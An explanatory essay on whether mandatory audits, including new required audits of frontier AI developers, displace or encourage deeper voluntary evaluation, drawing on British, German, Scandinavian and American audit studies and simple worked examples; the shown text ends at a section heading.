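# Do mandatory AI audits crowd out deeper voluntary evaluation?

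## How a required check could weaken or strengthen voluntary ones

In an audit, a qualified outsider examines an organisation's records, practices or products and reports whether its claims are true or whether it meets a standard. Some organisations buy audits because lenders, customers or insurers want to see one, and others because the law requires it. Such laws have long covered company accounts and now also apply to artificial intelligence. Since July 2026, an Illinois statute has required the leading AI laboratories to have their safety commitments independently audited every year, according to *Show Your Work* (2026) from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights.

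The usual economic argument for mandatory audits is that audits benefit people who do not pay for them. A bank or a prospective shareholder can read audited accounts for free, so companies that consider only their own gain will buy too few audits. The accounting scholar Clive Lennox presents this argument and two replies to it in *Voluntary Versus Mandatory Audits*, an article for Singapore's accountancy body, ISCA. The first reply is that the argument fails where few outsiders benefit, because shareholders can then decide whether an audit is worth its price. The second is that mandatory audits hide which companies would have chosen an audit anyway. The second reply reflects a wider worry that a company that would have paid for a thorough examination will settle for the one the law requires.

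### Terms

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes audits from verification and evaluation. Verification means checking whether a specific claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used to train a model. Evaluation is any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it. An audit may include both. In an audit, a qualified party works systematically from evidence to give assurance, which is justified confidence that a claim is accurate or that an organisation meets a standard.

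Audits differ greatly in depth, meaning how much the evaluator may see, test and publish, and how much skill and time go into the work. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels for audits of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models. At the lower levels, the auditor relies on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At higher levels, the auditor takes less on trust and examines the whole organisation, and at the highest level can rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues place the best practice of early 2026 at level one and judge levels three and four not yet feasible.

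The compliance floor is the least evaluation that satisfies a legal requirement. Crowding out occurs when a required check reduces the amount or quality of voluntary scrutiny, and crowding in occurs when it increases either. It is harder to show that the check caused a change than to show that a change occurred.

A law can affect outside checks in three ways. A mandated evaluation requires someone to carry out the check. In Britain, most cars more than three years old must pass a roadworthiness test every year. A mandated option protects someone's right to a check and lets that person decline it. When an older American house is sold, the Code of Federal Regulations (2020) gives the buyer ten days to have it inspected for lead paint before the contract binds, and the buyer may waive the inspection in writing. Mandated disclosure requires someone to reveal specified facts. In the same house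 sale, the seller must tell the buyer what he or she knows about lead paint but does not have to test for it, and the EPA, the US environmental regulator, expects the contract to confirm that the seller has complied.

The choice to have a check can belong to someone other than the party being checked. Under the British *Companies Act 2006*, members who hold a tenth of the shares in a company that is exempt from audit can require it to have one. The company cannot refuse, but it can go unaudited if no members ask for an audit.

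### Routes to crowding out

Economists have most closely studied how a required check affects the signal from a voluntary one, meaning what outsiders learn from an organisation's choice to be checked, apart from what the check finds. Lennox imagines Company A, which chooses an audit, and Company B, which does not. A lender may infer that A is the more trustworthy borrower. Once the law requires both to have audits, the lender can no longer draw that inference, and A loses one of its reasons for paying for an audit. Lennox and Pittman tested the idea in *Voluntary audits versus mandatory audits*, which studied British private companies after an audit requirement ended.

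*Enforcement and disclosure* (Franke and Simons, 2023) gives a mathematical model of a related mechanism, for firms that reveal their value to investors. It builds on an older result, which Franke and Simons explain in *How Enforcement Affects Disclosure* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. Buyers who cannot see quality offer an average price. The best seller reveals its quality to get more, which lowers the average for the remaining sellers. The next best seller then does the same, and so on until only the worst stays silent. The process stops early if some firms have no information to reveal, because buyers cannot distinguish them from firms hiding bad news.

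Franke and Simons then add a rule that firms worth less than a set threshold must disclose, and an enforcer who catches only some of the firms that break it. A caught firm must reveal its value and pay a penalty of ρ times the amount by which the market had overvalued it. If the chance of detection is φ, silence on average gains the firm (1 − φ) times the overvaluation and costs it φρ times the same amount. Silence therefore pays as long as φ is below 1/(1 + ρ), which is one half when ρ is 1. Tighter enforcement pushes the worst firms out of the silent group. The average value of the remaining silent firms rises, so investors pay more for a silent firm, and some good firms that used to disclose voluntarily stay silent instead.

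Total disclosure falls in this model, but prices end up closer to true values on average, so a drop in voluntary disclosure does not prove that outsiders are worse informed. The model's rule applies only to low-value firms, whereas an audit requirement usually covers both good and bad firms.

A mandate can also weaken voluntary audits by bringing in companies that never wanted one. If the law lets these companies choose and pay their auditor, they can look for the cheapest pass. *Audit Mandates, Audit Firms, and Auditors* (Breuer, Le and Vetter, 2023) found that the demand created by European Union audit mandates came from smaller companies with little reason of their own to buy an audit, and that smaller audit firms with less experienced auditors served it. The paper estimates that when the share of companies required to have an audit rises by ten percentage points, the number of audit firms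 in a country rises by 7%. Existing audit firms gain clients, but the average audit firm gets, if anything, smaller, because so many of the new firms are small. Much of this change comes from cheap audits being added to the good ones companies already bought. Crowding out occurs if companies that used to buy better audits switch to cheap ones because those now satisfy the law.

The people who rely on audits may also stop evaluating AI systems themselves. Brundage and colleagues count it as an advantage that businesses and government agencies could rely on a shared audit instead of doing their own evaluation, which many of them lack the expertise to do well. They add that an audit would help a business show afterwards that it had taken reasonable care. Both points hold if the audit is deep, but a customer with a certificate from a shallow audit has less reason to commission a better one, and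 may even be able to use the certificate as a legal defence. In *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, a study of environmental building rules in California, Simcoe and Toffel (2014) mention a similar possibility, that consumers may decide the public sector is already "doing enough".

A required audit could also leave less money and fewer skilled people for voluntary evaluation. Simcoe and Toffel describe a similar effect in purchasing, where public demand could displace private demand if supply cannot expand quickly. Within a company, the limit is the time of a few specialists. A security team that must document forty listed controls has less time for an open-ended attack exercise, which might have found a fault that is on nobody's list. Simcoe and Toffel also point out that a sharp pass/fail line can draw suppliers to just above it, including some that would have gone further.

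### Routes to crowding in

The California study found that a requirement increased voluntary certification instead of displacing it. It examined LEED (Leadership in Energy and Environmental Design), a private certificate for environmentally sound buildings. Some cities required their own municipal buildings to meet such a standard, but not private ones. Simcoe and Toffel compared 26 of these cities with 180 others of similar size and environmental preferences between 2001 and 2008. In the cities with a rule, private developers registered about 30% more buildings for the certificate, and about 22% more building professionals passed the LEED exam, though the second estimate was less certain. Neighbouring cities with no rule of their own showed smaller increases, of 12% and 10% respectively.

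Simcoe and Toffel's preferred explanation is that developers were waiting for architects and contractors who knew the standard, while the architects and contractors were waiting for customers. The city's guaranteed demand made training in the standard worth paying for, and private developers could then hire the people who had taken it. To test this further, Simcoe and Toffel used rules in distant cities to isolate changes in the supply of professionals, and found that more professionals led to more private registrations.

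This is good evidence that a requirement can build up a profession and spread a common method. It is weaker evidence about how a requirement affects the organisations subject to it, because the private developers were never subject to one and so had no required minimum to fall back to. Registration also records only an intention to seek the certificate. When Simcoe and Toffel followed the same cities from year to year, the effect remained positive but was statistically clear only for the neighbours. They caution against applying the result to markets where government is a small customer or where the standard is already mature.

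A required check can also make voluntary statements more believable. If an auditor will later check a company's results, managers know that an over-optimistic forecast is likely to be exposed, so investors have more reason to trust the forecasts they publish. Ball, Jayaraman and Shivakumar (2012), in *Audited financial reporting and voluntary disclosure as complements*, found that companies which committed to higher audit fees issued more frequent, more specific and more accurate forecasts. But companies choose how much to spend on audits, so those that are more open may simply invest more in auditing and also forecast more. Frankel, Kalay and colleagues, in *Complementarity between Audited Financial Reporting and Voluntary Disclosure*, partly avoided this problem by studying clients of Arthur Andersen, the audit firm that collapsed after the Enron scandal. These clients had to change auditors,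 and afterwards they published forecasts more often. Neither study measured whether companies bought additional outside checks, so applying their findings to voluntary evaluations is an inference.

A required minimum may also lead careful firms to exceed it by more. Ronnen (1991), in *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition*, modelled an industry where high-quality sellers already met a proposed minimum. The minimum forced low-quality sellers to improve, which made the products more similar and increased price competition. High-quality sellers raised their own quality to escape that competition, and all consumers ended up better off.

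The result depends on how firms compete. Valletti (2000), in *Minimum Quality Standards Under Cournot Competition*, found that a mildly restrictive minimum lowers total welfare if firms compete on quantity instead of price. Buehler and Schuett, in *Certification and minimum quality standards when some consumers are uninformed*, studied markets where only some buyers can observe quality. They showed that a minimum makes products more alike, which may keep competitors from entering. A certificate for goods above a threshold, by contrast, leaves firms free to choose their quality. For Ronnen's mechanism to apply to audits, customers must be able to recognise a better audit and be willing to pay more to a firm that has one.

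Policymakers have sometimes assumed that required checks strengthen voluntary ones. The US telecommunications agency, NTIA, stated in *Required Evaluations* (2024) that requiring independent evaluation of AI, where warranted, encourages stronger evaluation systems. This prediction is plausible and consistent with the case of the California professionals, but the agency was arguing for a policy and had no results from one to report.

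### When the audit stops being a signal

A small example shows how much depends on what outsiders can see. Ten firms want loans. Four are careful, and a lender expects to lose 2 on each. The other six are careless, with an expected loss of 10 each. Lenders charge each firm the loss they expect from it.

Suppose audits are voluntary and only the four careful firms choose one. Lenders charge those four firms 2 each and the six careless firms 10 each. This split lasts only if the careless firms would fail the audit or if passing it would cost them more than the 8 they would save.

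Now the law requires an audit of all ten, and the required audit is too shallow to distinguish careful from careless. Lenders can only charge the average:

(4 × 2 + 6 × 10) / 10 = 6.8

Each careful firm pays 4.8 more than before and each careless firm pays 3.2 less. The increases and the savings both total 19.2, so the rule has so far only moved money between firms. The damage comes from a weaker incentive to reform. Under voluntary audits, a careless firm that reformed and proved it would cut its charge from 10 to 2. Under the common charge, its reform lowers every firm's charge from 6.8 to 6.0, so the firm itself saves only 0.8.

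A careful firm would pay up to 4.8 for a deeper audit that set it apart again. If one firm buys it, the average charge for the other nine rises to 7.33, and the next careful firm would pay up to 5.33. The third would pay up to 6 and the fourth up to 6.86. Each departure raises the charge for the firms that remain, as in the older disclosure result, so all four careful firms can end up set apart as they were at the start, but now by a deeper audit.

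All of this assumes lenders can tell a deep audit from a shallow one. If both produce the same certificate, the firm can't get the 4.8, and the deeper audit is worth only what the firm learns from it, such as a fault it can repair before an accident. Crowding out through the signal therefore depends heavily on whether outsiders can tell how deep an audit went. A standard scale like the one Brundage and colleagues propose would help, as would a published account of what the auditor could examine. Cost matters too. If the deeper audit also satisfies the law, the firm pays only the difference in price, but if it must buy the required audit separately, it pays for both.

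### Counting depth

The signal example leaves out how many firms had no audit before the law. Suppose there are a hundred firms and each audit is scored for depth. Sixty firms voluntarily buy audits of depth 10 and forty buy none, for a total of 600. A law then requires every firm to have an audit of at least depth 3. The forty newly audited firms add 120 to the total, and each of the sixty that drops to the minimum reduces it by 7. The total is still 601 if seventeen firms drop, but it falls to 594 if eighteen do, even though official statistics show that every firm is audited.

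In general, if u firms had no audit, the required depth is m and the voluntary depth was d, the gain disappears once about um/(d − m) firms have dropped. The number is sensitive to where the floor lies:

| Required depth | Units added by the forty | Units lost per firm that drops | Dropping firms that cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 9 | 5 |
| 3 | 120 | 7 | 18 |
| 5 | 200 | 5 | 40 |
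| 6 | 240 | 4 | 60 |

Cutbacks in voluntary evaluation can easily cancel the gain from a token requirement. If the required depth is 6, the total cannot fall below its old level even if all sixty firms do only the minimum. A higher minimum also costs the forty firms more, which the table does not include.

Units of depth do not measure safety either, because where the effort goes can matter more than its total. If the serious faults can be found only at depth 8, the forty new audits find none of them, and every firm that drops to a shallower audit is a real loss. But if the forty are the most dangerous firms and a brief look would catch their worst failings, three units spent on one of them may prevent more harm than seven units lost at a careful firm. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) worked with an Indian environmental regulator that doubled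 inspections at a group of industrial plants and assigned the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. When inspectors chose which plants to visit, they went to half of them less than once a year and to those they expected to be dirtiest up to ten times. Duflo and colleagues estimate from their model that inspections targeted in this way cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. These were government inspections rather than voluntary audits, but the same concern applies to any rule that requires the same check of every firm, whatever its risk.

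Finding a fault does not fix it, and audits cannot detect some harms. *Does an audit mandate reduce fraud* found no evidence in its regressions that auditing significantly reduces fraud, one of the benefits policymakers expect from it.

### What to measure

Four outcomes are worth separating when a law introduces or removes a check, because they can move in different directions. The first is the number of checks, which includes both how many organisations have any check and how many go beyond the compliance floor. The second is quality, which includes depth and the evaluator's skill and independence. The third is content, meaning the questions the check covers. It is separate from quality because a thorough audit of the wrong items can displace a rougher look at the right ones. The fourth is signalling value, meaning what lenders, buyers or regulators can still infer from an organisation's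 choice. In the example of the hundred firms, the number with any check rises from sixty to a hundred at once, whatever happens to the other outcomes.

Comparing audits before and after the law is not enough to show crowding out. Suppose the sixty firms with deep audits change nothing. The average depth of an audit still falls from 10 to 7.2, because forty shallow audits have entered the count. A researcher who saw only the two averages might wrongly report a decline in voluntary effort. The comparison can also miss real crowding out. If the number of firms with deep audits would have grown to 75 without the law but stayed at 60, fifteen firms held back even though the count did not change.

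Timing also makes it hard to isolate the effect of a requirement. Legislators often act after a scandal, which can itself lead lenders and customers to ask for more scrutiny, whatever the law says. Organisations may also adjust before a rule takes effect. In California, building professionals in cities next to those adopting rules were already earning the LEED qualification at an unusually high rate before the rules came in, perhaps because public debate had made them predictable. Researchers therefore need to estimate what the same organisations would have done without the requirement. They can base that estimate on matched cities, on companies just below the size at which an audit duty begins, or on a repeal that frees some organisations and leaves similar ones bound.

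## Company audits in Britain and Germany

From 1967 to 1994 Britain required every private company to have an audit. It then lifted the requirement in stages, starting with the smallest companies. Germany requires audits only for companies above a certain size. In both countries, some companies must be audited while similar ones can choose, so researchers can estimate what a company would have done without the law.

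### The British exemption of 2004

British businesses paid for audits long before the law required any. Dedman, Kausar and Lennox (2013), in *The Demand for Audit in Private Firms*, cite evidence of voluntary audits as early as the fourteenth century, and evidence that the first statutory requirement, in 1844, wrote common practice into law. An act of 1948 let small family companies keep their accounts private and use less qualified auditors. Much larger businesses took advantage of this, and Parliament ended the arrangement in 1967. Every limited company then had to file annual accounts audited by an independent, qualified person.

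The justification in 1967 was the protection of creditors and the public. The owners of a limited company can lose only what they have put in, so if it fails, its suppliers, employees and the tax authority may go unpaid. They are among the outsiders who benefit from an audit without paying for it. That argument for a mandate is weaker for small private companies than for listed ones, because a small company's bank can ask for more information directly or refuse to lend without an audit.

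The first exemption, in 1994, covered small companies with a turnover of no more than £90,000. The largest extension took effect on 30 January 2004. A private company could then drop the audit if it met two of three conditions: turnover of at most £5.6 million, assets of at most £2.8 million and no more than 50 employees. It still had to publish accounts, so researchers could keep observing companies that no longer had an auditor.

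Lennox and Pittman studied 5,139 companies that gained this choice. In the first year 3,440 of them, or 67%, kept the audit and 1,699 dropped it, according to Lennox's article for ISCA. Dedman and colleagues followed a similar group of 6,274 companies for three years. The share with an audit fell from 71% in 2004 to 60% in 2005 and 52% in 2006. A count from the first year alone would have missed much of the auditing that companies had done only because the law required it.

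The companies most likely to keep the audit were riskier, wanted to raise capital, or had more scope for conflict between their managers and the people who financed them. Companies that bought other services from their auditor also tended to keep it. Companies seem to have chosen deliberately, although later decisions to drop the audit suggest that some kept it in 2004 out of habit.

American private companies give some idea of how much auditing happens where no law requires it. *Accounting Choices and Capital Allocation* (Lisowsky and Minnis, 2016) used confidential tax returns from all private companies with at least $10 million in assets between 2008 and 2010. Only 37% produced audited accounts under the accounting rules that listed companies must follow. Among companies with both outside debt and several owners, the figure was 40%. The average company had revenue of more than $70 million,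 far above the British limit, so even fairly large businesses may not choose to be audited.

### Keeping the audit as a signal

Lennox and Pittman could isolate the signal by looking at companies that had an audit both in 2003, when it was compulsory for them, and in 2004, when it was voluntary. Outsiders received the same assurance in both years, but in 2004 they also learned that these companies wanted an audit.

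The credit ratings of companies that kept the audit rose, even after Lennox and Pittman controlled for changes in the economy and in each company's size and performance. The ratings of companies that dropped the audit fell, but this is harder to interpret because these companies both lost the auditor's assurance and revealed their reluctance to be audited.

There are two reasons for some caution about the upgrades. Credit scores also rose between 2003 and 2004 among larger private companies that still had to be audited, so the exemption probably did not cause all of the raw improvement. The comparison also assumes that the audits stayed the same. An auditor whose client is free to leave may become more accommodating, and Swedish evidence discussed below suggests that some did. If lenders suspected this in Britain, they would have trusted the 2004 audits slightly less, and the upgrades would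 understate the value of the signal.

Kausar, Shroff and White (2016), in *Real effects of the audit choice*, examined whether the signal affected companies' borrowing, investment and income. British companies that visibly chose an audit increased their debt by 4 to 7% and their investment by 7 to 12%. Their cost of debt fell by 4 to 9%, and operating income rose by 6 to 12%. The effects were stronger among companies that had difficulty raising money, which is consistent with lenders responding to the signal.

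By contrast, companies that came back under the mandate borrowed and invested less and paid more for their debt. An improving economy cannot easily explain why the two groups moved in opposite directions. However, a company usually comes back under the mandate because it has grown, and growth itself may alter its borrowing. In South Korea, Kim and colleagues (2011) found that companies moving from no audit to a voluntary one saved more on interest than those moving to a compulsory one. Both groups gained an auditor's assurance, but only the first group had shown that it wanted an audit.

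Other research is less favourable to companies that volunteer. In *Cost of debt for private firms revisited*, Ichev, Koren and colleagues (2026) studied 7,420 small private firms that were free to go without an audit between 2006 and 2022. Those that chose one paid higher interest rates, by roughly 1.7 percentage points or more depending on the method, whether or not the auditor was one of the large international firms. Their reported earnings also predicted future performance less well. Ichev and colleagues conclude that risky firms buy audits to get loans they might otherwise be refused, and then pay interest rates that reflect the risk.

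These findings may be compatible with the British ones. A bank can require an audit before lending to a risky borrower and still charge it more than a sound, unaudited one. Audited firms would then pay more on average, even if each paid less than it would have without an audit. Lennox and Pittman avoid much of this problem by following the same companies from year to year. But the signal is not equally valuable everywhere. Norway exempted its smallest companies in 2011, and Langli (2015) found no sign that those that dropped the audit paid more interest or had more trouble getting credit. Each saved about 20,000 kroner (€2,000) after other costs.

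When audits are mandatory, outsiders can't see which companies would have chosen one, and who loses depends on which companies would have volunteered. If the volunteers are mostly sound companies, they lose the better terms they could have had. If they are mostly risky companies under pressure from a bank, they become harder to tell apart from other companies, and sound companies that would have gone without an audit have to buy one.

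### What companies paid under the mandate

Audit fees for 2003, the last year audits were compulsory, give some indication of whether companies that valued an audit had cut back to the legal minimum, which credit ratings cannot show. Companies that later kept the audit had paid an average of £5,680, compared with £4,270 for those that later dropped it. The difference remained highly significant after Lennox and Pittman controlled for company size, choice of audit firm and other influences on fees.

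Lennox concludes in an article for ISCA that the companies that left had been minimising the cost of an audit they did not want. The companies that stayed had paid about a third more than those that left, although the law would have accepted a cheaper audit from them too. The mandate had therefore not driven all willing buyers down to the level of the reluctant ones.

The mandate may still have lowered the fees these companies paid, but a rough calculation suggests it did not lower them enough to reduce total spending. The 1,699 companies that left in 2004 had spent about £7.3 million on audits the year before, or about £2,110 for each of the 3,440 that stayed. If the leavers would have bought nothing without the law, the mandate lowered total spending only if the average remaining company would otherwise have paid at least £7,790, or 37% more than it did. That seems unlikely, since nothing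 stopped these companies from paying more under the law. Counting the companies that left in 2005 and 2006 would probably make it less likely still, because their audits would add to the spending that depended on the law.

Fees are an imperfect measure of depth, since auditors also charge more for complicated books or a risky client. The higher fees might even be a result of the mandate, if careful companies were buying better audits to stand out, as in the earlier example of the ten borrowers. In the years after 2004, once audits were voluntary, the companies that kept buying them should have started to pay more if the mandate had been holding willing buyers back, and less if it had been pushing them to stand out with better audits.

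### The German size threshold

European Union law has required limited-liability companies to have audits since the 1980s. Member states may exempt private companies that fall below two of three limits, which each state sets for assets, sales and employees. Breuer, Le and Vetter compared German companies above and below Germany's limits. They report in their summary of the study that the mandate raised the likelihood of an audit by 63 percentage points.

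No more than 100% of companies can have an audit, so a jump this large means that at most 37% of those just below the threshold were buying one voluntarily. At least 63% of the audited companies just above it therefore had an audit only because of the law.

Many of these companies seem to have chosen cheaper audits. The four largest international audit firms, known as the Big Four, charge more than smaller firms and have a reputation for better work. Among audited companies, those just above the threshold were much less likely to use a Big Four firm than the pattern just below it would predict. This drop is striking because larger companies generally use the Big Four more. But an audit firm's name is only a rough guide to quality. Some small firms do careful work, and Arthur Andersen, which audited Enron, was one of the world's largest audit firms.

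Changes on the supply side are consistent with this. Across the EU, when the share of companies under a mandate rose by ten percentage points, a typical audit firm's clients became 5.8% smaller on average, and a standard measure of market concentration fell by 9%. In Germany the number of auditors grew but their average wage fell, even though extra demand for a service normally raises the wages of the people who provide it. Breuer and colleagues attribute the fall to the less experienced auditors who met the new demand.

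### Did willing buyers trade down?

Newcomers alone can lower the average, as in the earlier example of the hundred firms. The smaller Big Four share therefore does not show that any willing buyer switched to a cheaper auditor.

To illustrate the difficulty, suppose that 20 of 100 companies just below the threshold have a voluntary audit, 8 of them by a Big Four firm. Of 100 similar companies just above it, 83 would then have an audit, in line with the jump of 63 points. The table compares three ways those 83 might choose their auditors.

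| Situation | Willing companies using the Big Four | Reluctant companies using the Big Four | Big Four share of audited companies | Big Four clients per 100 companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 8 | 0 | 40% | 8 |
| Above it, no one trades down | 8 | 6 | 17% | 14 |
| Above it, four trade down | 4 | 6 | 12% | 10 |
| Above it, four trade down and reluctant companies all buy cheaply | 4 | 0 | 5% | 4 |

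The Big Four share falls by more than half even if every willing company keeps the auditor it would have chosen anyway. A better test is to count Big Four clients among all companies, including those without an audit. If companies on either side of the threshold are otherwise alike, a fall in that number at the threshold would mean that some willing companies had chosen a smaller auditor instead of a Big Four firm. A rise would not rule this out, because reluctant companies that chose the Big Four could offset the losses.

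Companies can also influence which side of the threshold they are on. One that dislikes audits might delay hiring or hold down its assets to stay exempt. Unusually many of the companies just below the threshold would then be ones that would buy the cheapest possible audit or none, so their choices would be a poor guide to what companies above it would have done without a mandate.

Breuer, Le and Vetter attribute the lower Big Four share to companies that would not have bought an audit without the mandate. The falling wages and the entry of small audit firms fit that account, as do the British fees, which show reluctant and willing companies buying different audits under the same law. The study gives strong evidence that a mandate adds many cheap audits to the market, but much weaker evidence that companies already buying good audits switch to worse ones, since all its main results could have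 occurred without any such switch.

### Companies outside the rule

A requirement can also affect companies it does not cover. *When you talk, I remain silent* (Breuer, Hombach and Müller, 2021) examines this effect in German companies' published accounts. A lender that knows the finances of most builders in a town can make a reasonable guess about the others. When the law makes most of them publish more, the others can therefore publish less without lenders becoming more uncertain about them.

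German law required limited-liability companies to publish their accounts, but the authorities did not enforce this effectively until a reform in 2007. Companies whose owners had unlimited liability were exempt. Breuer, Hombach and Müller examined the records of Creditreform, Germany's largest corporate credit bureau, before and after the reform. Afterwards, the bureau had about 68% more accounts from regulated companies and about 43% fewer from unregulated ones. The bureau estimates missing figures from other companies in the same industry, so the newly published accounts reduced its need to obtain others privately.

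This evidence covers what one credit bureau collected, and other changes around 2007 could have contributed to the result. Breuer, Hombach and Müller therefore also compared limited companies on either side of the line between small and medium-sized. Small companies had to publish only a short, unaudited balance sheet. Medium-sized ones had to publish a detailed, audited balance sheet, an income statement, longer notes and a management report. They compared the length of each company's filings with the number of times people had opened them online. As a guide to what companies would disclose voluntarily, they used much larger companies, which have their own reasons to publish more than the law requires.

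By that standard, medium-sized companies near the line disclosed about 65% more than expected, and small companies near it disclosed about 35% less. The gap was wider in industries where companies tend to do well or badly at the same time, and in local industries with more medium-sized companies. Both patterns fit the explanation that small companies relied on what outsiders could learn from other companies. The exact percentages depend on the benchmark, but the choice of benchmark cannot easily explain why the gap varied this way.

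The estimates imply that when regulated companies disclose 10% more, unregulated ones disclose about 5% less. If the two groups were equal in number and started from the same level, total disclosure would still increase. It would fall only if unregulated companies outnumbered regulated ones by almost two to one and all of them reacted as strongly as those near the threshold for regulation. That strong a reaction is doubtful for very small businesses with little to disclose.

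Audits probably have smaller spillovers than accounts do. One builder's accounts contain information about local demand and prices that other builders can use, but an auditor's confirmation that those accounts are honest reveals little about the honesty of anyone else's. Spillovers can also encourage voluntary effort, as in California, where cities' rules for their own buildings helped private developers find trained professionals.

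### What other people lost when audits became optional

The case for compulsory audits depends mainly on their benefit to people who cannot demand an audit themselves. A bank can make an audit a condition of a loan, but a tax authority or a small supplier usually has to rely on what the company publishes. If audits do benefit these people, companies that stop having them would probably leave more errors in their accounts, pay less tax or commit more fraud.

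Accounts seem to get worse when companies drop the audit. British companies that dropped it after 2004 reported higher profits than those that kept it, but were less cautious in their accounting, for example about recognising losses. Denmark exempted small holding companies from the audit requirement in 2012. *Relief of the statutory audit obligation* (2019), by the Danish national audit office, Rigsrevisionen, describes a government evaluation that found more errors in the accounts of companies without an independent auditor. Among companies that did use an auditor, the error rate was about the same whether they bought a full audit or a cheaper service. Companies without an auditor may have been more careless to begin with, and the ministry could not determine whether an audit would have caught their mistakes.

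The same Danish evaluation, which came two years late, found no difference in tax compliance between holding companies with and without an audit. That finding offers limited reassurance. The tax ministry had warned in 2012 that the exemption could weaken compliance, and had estimated that monitoring the exempt companies would take about ten additional staff-years. But Rigsrevisionen found that the tax administration neither increased its checks nor recorded any data on the tax consequences before 2018.

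Swedish evidence on tax is more worrying. Since 2011 a Swedish company has needed an audit only if it exceeds at least two of three low limits in two consecutive years: revenue of 3 million kronor (about €270,000), assets of 1.5 million kronor and three employees. Ting Dong, Milda Tylaite and Ryan Wilson studied companies that kept the audit after it became voluntary. According to the Stockholm School of Economics' summary of their work, *What does voluntary auditing imply for small private firms' practices?*, the income tax these companies paid fell by 19% relative to companies still under the mandate, and they avoided tax about as much as companies with no audit.

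The researchers attribute the result to auditors losing bargaining power. Under the mandate, a client that disliked its auditor's advice had to find another auditor, who might give the same advice. Once audits were voluntary, the client could stop having them, so the auditor had a reason to give way. This matters for crowding out because these companies chose to keep paying for audits, yet the audits appear to have restrained them less once they were free to stop. If so, the mandate had been improving the quality of audits that companies would have bought anyway. The estimate assumes that, without the exemption, exempt companies would have changed in similar ways to the larger ones still under the mandate.

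An American exemption had a related effect on organisations that stayed under the rule. Nonprofits that spend large federal grants must hire a private auditor to check that they comply with federal regulations. In 2015 the government raised the threshold for this audit from $500,000 to $750,000, which exempted about 10% of the organisations. *Contagious Deregulation* found that auditors who lost clients below the new threshold became more lenient towards the clients they still had above it, presumably because they were more afraid of losing them. Exempting some organisations can therefore weaken the audits that are still required, as well as voluntary ones.

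The Swedish National Audit Office concluded in *Abolition of audit obligation for small limited companies* (2017) that the reform had brought few benefits, increased the risk of tax evasion and made economic crime harder to fight. It recommended bringing the requirement back, but the smallest companies were still exempt in 2026.

Researchers have found less support for the other public benefits of a mandate. In *How Does Financial-Reporting Regulation Affect Industry-Wide Resource Allocation?*, Breuer (2021) studied the duty to publish accounts separately from the duty to have them audited. Publication spread ownership more widely and increased competition. The only effect Breuer found for compulsory audits was a fixed cost that discouraged smaller companies from entering the market. Breuer, Le and Vetter looked for gains in productivity, tax collection and well-being across the EU and found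 none of any significance. Their tax result is hard to reconcile with the Swedish one, although a change among very small companies might be too small to show up in a country's total tax revenue.

The Swedish law seemed better designed to reduce fraud than to provide other benefits, because Swedish auditors must report suspected economic crimes to the authorities. In *Does Mandatory Auditing Reduce Fraud?*, Alexeyeva, Frii and colleagues (2026) tested this on more than 6,000 very small bankrupt companies by matching their directors to official records of people suspected or convicted of economic crimes. Their finding of no clear reduction, mentioned in the previous section, covers accounting, tax and other fraud. Studying bankrupt companies makes sense because bankruptcy trustees uncover much of the fraud in small businesses, but the result may not hold for companies that survive. Auditors'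 reports of suspected crimes could also make fraud at audited companies more likely to enter the records, which would hide some of any deterrent effect.

Companies whose auditor had resigned were more likely to have directors suspected of accounting fraud. Alexeyeva and colleagues found signs that this link was stronger when audits were voluntary than when they were compulsory. A supplier who noticed a resignation could therefore learn more from it after the exemption than before.

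## Audits of American public companies in 1934 and after 2002

The British and German evidence comes mostly from small companies, where the main outsider reading the accounts is a bank. American companies with publicly traded shares are more like frontier AI developers, which are few and large, make decisions that affect many people who have no dealings with them, and let outsiders evaluate some of their models before any law required it. About 10 million people owned shares in American public companies by 1930, and few of them could have demanded to see the books. Yet most of the companies were paying for audits before the federal government required them.

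Federal law made an audit of the annual accounts compulsory for American public companies in 1934. Since 2004 it has also required many of them to get their auditor's opinion on their internal controls, the routines that keep errors and fraud out of the accounts, such as a rule that two people must approve a large payment.

### Most companies already had an audit

Until the 1930s, federal law did not require most companies to be audited. After the stock market crash of 1929, Congress passed the Securities Act of 1933, which required audited accounts from companies newly listing their shares and let investors sue negligent auditors. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which by the end of that year required exchange-listed companies to have their annual accounts audited. The rule did not cover companies whose shares traded over the counter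 (outside the exchanges) or railways, whose books federal inspectors already examined.

Bourveau, Breuer and colleagues (2021), in *Public Company Auditing Around the Securities Exchange Act*, collected the annual reports of 1,528 public companies up to 1940 and used software to search them for an auditor's statement. Fewer than 30% of companies had one in 1900, compared with 73% in 1931 and 80% in 1933. In April 1932 the New York Stock Exchange began asking companies that sought a listing to commit to annual audits, so some of the late rise followed a private requirement, but most companies already had an audit by then.

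The share rose to 84% in 1934 and 87% in 1937. It had been climbing for decades, so the mandate does not explain all of the rise. Bourveau and colleagues estimate that the mandate added between 4 and 6 percentage points after allowing for the trend. Comparisons with companies outside the mandate gave estimates of up to 8 points, but they could not clearly distinguish any of these from zero. Companies without an audit also did not adopt one any faster. Among those that had none the year before, 26% had one in 1933, 27% in 1934 and 16% in 1935.

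Congress knew it was requiring something most companies already did. The president of the New York accountants' society told a Senate committee in 1933 that 85% of listed companies had audits. The committee's chairman wondered why the law should require what was already usual practice, and another senator pointed out that the audits had not prevented the crash.

Four-fifths of the companies already had audits, so the mandate added few new ones. Any crowding out would have to appear in the audits of those companies.

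### Choosing an auditor

For each company, Bourveau and colleagues compared the auditor it chose with all the others it could have chosen that year. Companies favoured auditors with many clients and no dominant one, who could more easily refuse a client that wanted a favourable opinion because they didn't depend on its business. Companies also preferred auditors with offices nearby, who would know local business conditions, and there is some evidence that they preferred specialists in their own industry. A company that wanted an audit only for show would have had little reason to look for these qualities.

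These preferences seem to have weakened slightly after 1934. In one estimate, companies' aversion to auditors that depended on a few clients fell by about a quarter. Bourveau and colleagues raise the possibility that the mandate made companies less careful about whom they hired, which would explain the pattern. But only some of the changes were statistically clear, and nearly a quarter of the audited reports after 1934 came from companies with no earlier audit on record. As in Germany, the change could therefore be due to companies that bought an audit only to comply.

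### Longer, narrower and more uniform statements

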